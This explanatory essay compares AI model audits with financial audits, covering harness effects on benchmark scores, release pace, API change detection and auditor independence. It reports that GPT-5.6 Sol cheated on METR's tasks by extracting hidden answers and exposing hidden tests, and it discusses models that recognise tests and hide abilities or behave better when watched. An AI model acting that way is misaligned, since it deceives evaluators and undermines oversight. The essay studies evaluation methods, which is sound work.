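Cost doesn't always prevent thorough testing. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Longer tasks could cost much more. AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens.

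AISI still keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running comparison of models. It says the limit understates what the models can do, but without it they would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A test designed to compare models can therefore be a poor measure of the most a model can do, and a reader who sees only the score won't know which kind of test the auditor ran.

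### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one move to the next. The standard harness, used for every company's models, let Astra carry forward notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's own context management, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations.

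The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management. Spending doesn't explain the gap either, because the 99.9% run cost less (about $19,000) than the 62.7% run (about $26,000).

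OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism in July. The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its explanation.

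ARC Prize uses the standard harness score to compare models under identical conditions, and the other score to show how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Someone comparing Astra with a competitor's model should therefore look at the first score, but someone assessing what a hostile user could do with Astra should look at the second, since any customer can use those features.

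Readers confused the two almost immediately. OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. This is like comparing one company's revenue with another's profit. TNW admits that its own launch coverage also compared the two scores.

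### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Two auditors can also disagree about a model after watching it do the same things. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of more than 100 software tasks, which take a human between a few minutes and a day. METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests.

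METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting those runs as successes raised it above 270 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

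More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to count a run in which the model cheats. Stealing the answer is a failure if the auditor wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job, but it is closer to a demonstration of the risk if the concern is that the model breaks out of restrictions. Leaving these runs out isn't neutral either, since it removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks.

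Scoring errors can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though its makers had reviewed it and tested it adversarially before release. One task's checker rejected any solution that changed even one byte of a database file, a rule missing from the instructions. After the repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than 10 percentage points, though the overall ranking changed little. Time limits caused more than half of the remaining failures. With more time, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, so the original test had mostly measured speed.

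### What the evaluator may use

An auditor can only use the methods that the developer's terms of access permit. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the classic statement of this problem. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code and data from the model's development.

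| Access | What the evaluator can do | Where it stood in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send prompts and read answers, with safeguards switched on | Most outside evaluators in December 2025 |
| Fewer safeguards and visible reasoning | Look for abilities behind refusals and read how the model reached an answer | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Weights or a training service | Train the model further and examine its internal calculations | Not on the list of what METR received for that test |
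| Company records | Compare test results with training records, internal tests and incidents | Partly, in METR's six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face |

For the June test, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. This was far more than most evaluators got. But METR says that evaluators can't use a traditional pre-release test to confirm whether a model is learning to evade the company's monitoring, because confirming it requires deep access to internal systems.

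An evaluator's skill and access can change a score greatly. Suppose a model refuses all 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. An evaluator with ordinary access who fails to get round the refusals reports a success rate of 0%. Another evaluator makes the same requests to a version without refusals and gets working help with 30. Both reports are accurate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

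### One limit, opposite opinions

A financial auditor's opinion depends on whether an error exceeds a threshold, and proposals for AI audits often include thresholds too. The thresholds in the table below are invented, but the results are those described above.

| Subject and invented limit | One procedure | Opinion | Another procedure | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, below 80% on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness: 62.7% | Within limit | OpenAI's context management: 99.9% | Over limit |
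| GPT-5.6 Sol, below 50 hours on software tasks | Cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours | Within limit | Cheating counts as success: over 270 hours | Over limit |
| Best models, below 8 hours on cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens: about 2 hours | Within limit | 50 million tokens: about 14 hours | Over limit |

An honest auditor could follow either procedure in each row. A developer that could choose between the two auditors would pick the one whose procedure gave the more favorable result, so anyone who sets a limit also has to specify the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. Even then, a regulator may fix a procedure that seems to give models ample resources today but turns out to give them too few in a year.

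In practice, evaluators weigh more than one number. METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. Financial auditors use similar professional judgement when they find one account unclear and look for other evidence. However, the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and financial auditors give less weight to evidence from the client.

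### Models that recognise the test

A warehouse manager who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow stock from another site for the day. Auditors can reduce this risk by arriving unannounced or counting every site at the same time. AI evaluators face a harder version of this problem, because the model may recognise the test from its contents.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human raters and 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better. METR gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment.

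If a model recognises a test, it might act differently, which weakens two kinds of evidence. It could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, widening the gap between the auditor's best score and the true maximum. It could also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Even a million clean test conversations would then put no limit on its failure rate outside the test. In either case, a demonstrated success is still good evidence.

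Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR, because it thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because it might have learned to hide them. Financial auditors are similarly suspicious of books that look too clean, but they can check the figures with the bank.

METR's 2024 guidelines suggest checking evaluators with a "password-locked" model. Researchers train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and then see whether evaluators without the password can recover it. This is like planting a false invoice to see whether an auditor finds it. If the evaluators fail, their negative results are little evidence that a model lacks an ability. Even if they succeed, they have only shown that they can defeat one artificial kind of hiding, and a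 model that hides an ability without having been deliberately trained to may do so differently.

### Financial auditors differ too

Defenders of AI audits can reply that nobody expects two accountants to do identical work. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed from the 2023 inspection year, and in 39% from 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. For the Big Four's US firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rates don't represent all audits, and a deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, these rates make it hard for the accounting profession to demand perfect consistency from AI evaluators.

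The result of a financial audit also depends partly on the individual accountant. In *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?*, Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) studied Sweden, where the partner in charge signs the audit report by name. They looked at warnings that a company might not survive. Some partners tended to omit warnings that turned out to be needed, while others tended to give ones that turned out to be unnecessary. These tendencies persisted over time and extended to a partner's other clients.

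The reply refutes the argument that AI audits are worthless because evaluators disagree, but it is less successful against the lower-bound problem. When PCAOB inspectors criticise an audit, they open the auditor's files, see which invoices the auditor tested and decide whether that was enough. Another accountant can retest those invoices and check the ones the first auditor skipped. Both accountants work from the same ledger, and if they disagree about whether a payment arrived, they can usually settle it by checking the bank statement.

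A second AI evaluator can also repeat the first one's work. With the same model, prompts, harness and budget, the two scores should match apart from chance. But this confirms only that the first evaluator's methods produced the score it reported. To check a claim that the model can't do something, the second evaluator has to try methods the first one missed, and it may never know whether it has missed others.

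Accounting estimates such as goodwill raise a similar difficulty, but an auditor can check the balances around the estimate against outside documents. In a test of what a model can't do, the uncertain part is the main conclusion.

### Disclosing the effort and repeating the work

Readers could judge a negative result better if they knew how hard the evaluators had tried. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting this. An audit card would state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. The auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

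For the network attack, the entry on effort might read: "Three testers spent six weeks on the version without refusals. They allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task. The best method solved 4 of 100 tasks, up from 3 before the last tenfold increase in tokens." An insurer could compare this effort with the resources of a likely attacker, which it couldn't do if it had only the 4% success rate.

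Evaluators seldom disclosed their access and resources, or how they were chosen and paid, in 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025. Staufer and colleagues scored the reports from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average was 1.15 for describing methods but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen reports disclosed nothing about access, seven disclosed a little, and none gave a full account. The average for how evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15.

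Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators had worked. A card can accurately describe a weak test. Disclosure also carries a risk that has no close equivalent in accounting, since instructions for getting dangerous help from a model would be useful to criminals. The Singapore Consensus notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A public card could state the budget, the staff time and the type of access, and leave the prompts for reviewers who work under confidentiality.

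Re-performance by a second evaluator would test the work itself. The second team would first repeat a sample of the original runs, which should expose errors in scoring or reporting, and then try to beat the first team's best score within a fixed budget. METR's guidelines similarly recommend that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team ideally then tries to do so. AISI's study with Irregular uses the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the limit were a 10% success rate and the first team had stopped at 2 million tokens, a second team that used 50 million would reverse the opinion.

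Informal second evaluations already happen. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. The claim is the vendor's own, and a fair comparison would require the same puzzles. A formal second evaluation would settle such doubts by giving both teams the same tasks and scoring rule.

The second team also needs the same access. If the first team used a version without refusals and the second gets the public product, a lower score can't be used to judge the first team's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to share sensitive material with auditors, such as letting part of the team see it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer could extend the same terms to the second team.

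Even an attempt to repeat a test exactly can fail because the test itself has changed. Of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench, 12 had changed after release because they depended on software packages, websites or other outside material. An evaluator who reran them months later would have been running a different test, even if the model had stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by saving a copy of everything a task depends on, much as financial auditors keep copies of contracts.

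Agreement between two teams is only modest evidence that both are right. Buchanan and colleagues had two AI agents, built on models from different companies, look for defects in the same 89 tasks, and the agents mostly agreed. But the benchmark's maintainers in the end repaired only 57% of the tasks that the audit procedure flagged, and the procedure missed 29% of the tasks they repaired. Two human teams that learned their methods from the same papers could also miss the same problems, so the second team should include people with different training, such as working penetration testers for a claim about cyberattacks.

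METR also suggests comparing evaluators' predictions with what models later do. If a firm had said a model lacked 20 abilities and users demonstrated six of them within a year, readers would know how much to trust the firm's next negative result.

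## Time: models change faster than audits

A year of use would be a good test of an evaluator's predictions, but few developers leave a model unchanged for a year. Companies change constantly too, but financial auditors have ways to handle this, most of which depend on the ledger.

### The balance-sheet date

When a company's financial year ends on 31 December, the audit opinion on its accounts covers that year and the company's position on 31 December, the balance-sheet date, even if the auditor signs the opinion in March.

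The company keeps trading while the auditor works, and some events in that period affect the accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2801*, a "subsequent event" happens after the balance-sheet date but before the company issues its accounts, and is important enough to require an adjustment or a note. Suppose a customer that owes 5 million on 31 December goes bankrupt on 20 January. If the customer was already failing in December, the debt was worth less than the books showed, and the company corrects the figure. If a fire destroys a factory on 20 January, the December figures were right, and the company describes the loss in a note. A separate PCAOB standard covers facts that existed on the date of the auditor's report but were discovered later.

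Auditors can also do some of the work early. If they count the stock on 30 November, they can add December's deliveries and subtract December's sales to get the figure for 31 December. Next year's audit starts from this year's closing balances. Even if the company has switched from making chairs to making tables, auditors still check its stock, sales and debts.

An AI auditor can't carry a result forward like this. Suppose a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in November, and the developer trained it for another 500 steps in December. Nobody can calculate the new refusal rate from those two facts, so the auditor has to test the model again.

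### What can change after the test

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But the developer can also change a customer's experience in many ways without changing the weights.

| What changes | Example | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training to block a new way round the refusals | A new version name, if the developer announces one |
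| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A new line telling the model to be brief | Different answers, but usually not the instruction |
| Safeguards around the model | A looser filter on questions about viruses | Fewer refusals, but not the filter's settings |
| Tools and harness | Software that discards old reasoning to save computing | Forgetful or odd behaviour |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model or server | Usually nothing in any single answer |
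| Compression (storing the weights less precisely) | A cheaper copy takes over at busy times | Perhaps slightly worse answers |
| Users' behaviour | Criminals share a new way round the safeguards | Nothing, unless someone publishes it |

Anthropic has described two such episodes in unusual detail. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

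An auditor could easily have missed this. Someone who sent 100 independent requests in early August had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an auditor who tested Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly not have seen it. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

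The second episode lasted from 4 March to 20 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company first lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and told users. Three weeks later, it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug caused this to happen on every turn. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, which made the model worse at programming. The API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the same models through it would have found no change.

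### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can look for hidden changes with statistical tests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a company's service with answers from a copy of the model that they know to be genuine. A model picks its words partly at random, so two answers from the same model will usually differ. The test measures whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. If k is the similarity of two answers, A the genuine copy and B the service, the test estimates

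(average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B).

The result is close to zero if the two sources are the same. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compression.

Tests in summer 2024 found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of the 31 would have failed by chance. Some services' answers differed more from the genuine model's than those of an entirely different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar.

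Outsiders can't check a closed model such as Claude against a genuine copy, but they can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services, each a particular model from a particular provider. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Over more than four months they identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

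These 37 changes came from 42.8 years of combined observation, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, about one service in 20 would change during a three-week assessment. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on a fixed version of a model. However, the method ignored small shifts, and a change to a filter on finished answers might not have affected the first token. The method also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did.

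Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are tied, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, as low as possible. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to about 51%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%, so a few repeated requests will usually reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

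When a test signals that a model has changed, it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers run the same model in different ways, so a test has to tolerate ordinary variation. The paper's test gave false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

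Compression can be harder to detect. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), about 72 requests were enough to detect a heavily compressed copy that answered a tenth of them, but only with prompts that allowed varied answers. Another kind of prompt barely distinguished the compressed copy from the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model.

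Brundage and colleagues list similar problems from evaluators' experience. Developers update models during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, and introduce new reasoning settings without warning. Overloaded providers switch to compressed or weaker models without telling anyone. Evaluators also face tight request limits and bugs that appear only after hours of testing. The list doesn't include how often any of this happens or at which companies. Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

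### Five releases in 111 days

Even if models never changed after testing, developers would keep releasing new ones. Anthropic released five between 9 June and 28 September 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. The table assumes that a three-week assessment of each model began on its release date.

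| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since previous release | End of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – | 30 June |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 14 August |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 22 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 13 October |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 6 | 19 October |

One team could have kept up until September, when it would have finished assessing Fable 5.1 on the day Opus 5.5 came out. Six days later, the work would have required a second team. Testing before release would give customers the results sooner, but the five assessments would still take 15 weeks of work.

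A yearly audit would have fallen much further behind. Suppose the auditor examined the models on offer on 30 June and reported 60 days later, on 29 August. Opus 5 would already have been on sale for five weeks, and Fable 5.1 would appear three days later. The next report would not arrive until August 2027.

The problem is somewhat less serious than these dates suggest. The release of Opus 5 didn't make a finding about Fable 5 false, and a hospital that still uses Fable 5 can rely on that finding if nothing else has changed. A bank's balance sheet can also change greatly in the 60 days after its year-end, but investors can still use last year's profits and debts to value the bank today. The finding about Fable 5 is much less useful to a customer who has moved to Opus 5.5, because the new model may have abilities and faults that the old one lacked.

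### Findings that expire

Auditors could state when a finding stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until someone reviews the change. Staufer and colleagues similarly want audit reports to include "obsolescence criteria", such as substantial further training, new components or a new kind of use, and to say whether the auditors will repeat the work.

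It is hard to choose conditions for a certificate that are neither too strict nor too loose. If a certificate for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had specified the exact system prompt, it would have lapsed on 20 April 2026, when Anthropic removed the line about brevity, even though the removal improved the product. A certificate that specified only the weights would have stayed valid while the line was harming the product. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed equivalent of financial materiality for such changes.

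One proposal is to match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the API and its settings continuously. Auditors would not have to interview the board again after every release, but the five models released in 111 days would still have required five reviews.

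Someone also has to notice that a condition no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to tell auditors about planned changes. The statistical tests could catch some changes that a company didn't mention, and an evaluator embedded in the company might hear of them sooner. None of these methods would have caught the March 2026 bug on the first day, because Anthropic didn't know about it and the API still worked normally.

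### "Similarly safe" models

The EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from some repeat work. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. This safety comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. Developers also don't have to publish certain safety summaries for a similarly safe model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

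This is sensible for a minor update, since fully evaluating every small change would take up scarce experts' time. But similar scores are weak evidence of similar safety. If two models each answer 80% of 500 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Two models can also have the same biology scores even though users can get one of them to help with a weapon much more easily. The comparison therefore has to include the safeguards and the model's behaviour under attack, which requires much of the work the exemption was meant to save.

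If a developer could compare each new model only with its predecessor, four successive gains of 3 points would add up to 12, even though each step looked small. Requiring a reference model that has itself complied limits this drift. The exemption suits a cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship model, which developers usually release because it can do more.

Brundage and colleagues see a need for similar criteria when the model stays the same but the product around it changes, for example by allowing the model a larger token budget.

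### Continuous auditing

Accountants have long looked for ways to audit without waiting for the end of the year. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper proposed continuous auditing in 1991, in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*. With this method, software takes figures from the company's systems as they run, compares them with what the auditor expects, and raises an alarm when they differ. For example, it can check every night whether the day's invoices match its deliveries.

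An AI version could send a model the same set of test prompts every night, along with the prompts that detect changes in the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention an early project of this kind, stampr-AI, which checks APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint". After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Unlike the nightly check of invoices, which covers every invoice, the nightly test of a model covers only the chosen prompts. A developer that learned the prompts could train the model to do well on them, so the auditor would have to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. New prompts would make it harder to tell whether a lower score came from a change in the model or from a harder test. The auditor could run the old and new prompts side by side for a few weeks before retiring the old ones.

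### What controls over changes can show

Accountants can reply that auditors don't need to retest everything. Suppose a company's billing program multiplies quantity by price and adds tax. The auditor checks the program on a few invoices, then examines the controls over changes to it: who may change the code, who reviews and tests each change, and who approves its release. If the controls work and nobody has changed the program, it will calculate later invoices by the same rules. If someone has changed it, the auditor can test the part that changed.

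This works because the program has a specification, so a tester knows the right total, and because adding a discount rule to a well-built program doesn't change the tax rule. A change to a model's weights usually affects more than its intended target. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. Their test could distinguish its continuations from the original model's, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. The difference may have been harmless, but an auditor couldn't have known from the description of the training data where to look for a harmful one.

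Changes around the model look more like ordinary software changes, yet Anthropic's controls didn't stop the bug of March 2026. The bug passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the product didn't catch it. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. The line about brevity also went through weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. An auditor who examined only the paperwork for these changes could reasonably have concluded that the process was sound.

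Anthropic has since tightened the process. It says it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and will release changes that might make the models less capable gradually, after a waiting period. An auditor could use Anthropic's records to verify that it followed these steps, and the conclusion could cover many releases. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that the American and Canadian accountants' institutes suggest a period of perhaps six months or a year.

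Such a conclusion is stronger evidence about a model's behaviour for some changes than for others. If a developer restores an earlier version, and the files and settings match those the auditor tested, the old results largely apply again. If the developer edits the system prompt, the old results apply to the extent that the developer's tests would have caught a harmful edit. If the model has new weights, a sound process shows that the developer ran the required tests and released the model only if it passed. The evidence about the new model's behaviour comes from those tests and depends on their quality.

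An auditor could measure how well a developer's release checks work by planting faults. With the developer's agreement, the auditor would submit ten altered versions, for example one with a weakened filter and another that loses its reasoning after an idle hour, and count how many the checks stopped before release. The more they stopped, the more trust they would deserve, at least for the kinds of fault the auditor had thought to plant.

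## Independence: who pays and checks the auditors

An auditor needs a developer's permission to plant faults in its release process, and an auditor who finds too many problems may not get permission again. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law gives those auditors strong reasons to be honest through licences, lawsuits and inspections. These safeguards don't depend on a ledger, so they look easier to copy for AI audits than the tests of accounts.

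### What stands behind the signature

In the United States, accountants must pass exams and gain experience before a state board will license them, and the board can withdraw the licence for misconduct. A firm that audits listed companies must also register with the PCAOB. An auditor who approves false accounts to please one client therefore risks losing all their other clients.

The law also limits what else the firm may sell to a company it audits. The firm can't keep the company's books, design its financial systems or value its assets, because it would then have to check its own work. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A committee of the company's independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't choose who examines them.

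Investors who lose money can sue auditors, although courts have worried about how far auditors' liability should extend. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, because the auditor's contract was with the borrower. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Federal securities laws later gave investors wider rights to sue.

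The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review audit files, and the PCAOB can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so they can't withhold the money if they dislike its findings.

### Enron and Wirecard

Congress wrote many of these rules because of Enron. In 2000 the company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron, but the Houston partners who managed the account had built their careers on it. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising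 on the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned most consulting for audit clients, limited lead partners to five consecutive years on a client's audit, and gave independent directors control over hiring the auditor. The PCAOB replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another.

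Wirecard's auditor, EY, failed at the more basic task of checking that the company's money existed. EY had approved the German company's accounts for about a decade when Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion, supposedly in Philippine bank accounts, probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to keep there, and had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. German legislators responded by making listed companies change audit firms after ten years, further restricting the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit, and raising the limit on auditors' liability for negligence. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

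Stricter independence rules might not have prevented the Wirecard failure, but a letter from the auditor to the bank could have exposed the problem. An AI evaluator often has no comparable third party to ask, so readers have to rely more on the evaluator and on what the developer chose to show it.

### Too few clients to lose one

Brundage and colleagues want no single client to provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. In other fields, they note, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If every client pays the same, an auditor needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also serve companies outside the frontier. Even a firm well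 below the limit can have staff who depend on one client, as Enron's auditor did.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by not charging developers. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026). It had fewer than 50 full-time staff, but in August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. An evaluator with that much money can risk displeasing a developer, but it still depends on its donors, who may have their own views about AI.

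In September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. Anthropic said it would pay for this directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

An evaluator that is financially independent of a developer still depends on it for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that developers will invite them again. METR could refuse OpenAI's money, but it would still need the company's consent to study its unreleased models.

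Many experts have a stake in the result because they own shares in frontier developers, and those who worked for a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Barring them all from audits could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would therefore forbid the lead auditor to own shares directly in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

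### Access on the developer's terms

The law requires a listed company to have an audit. If the company withholds evidence, the auditor can qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, and investors will notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. But as long as access is voluntary, an AI developer can refuse to be audited.

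OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and three accounts of the programme: NPR's, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

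| Organisation | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the company's monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
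| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

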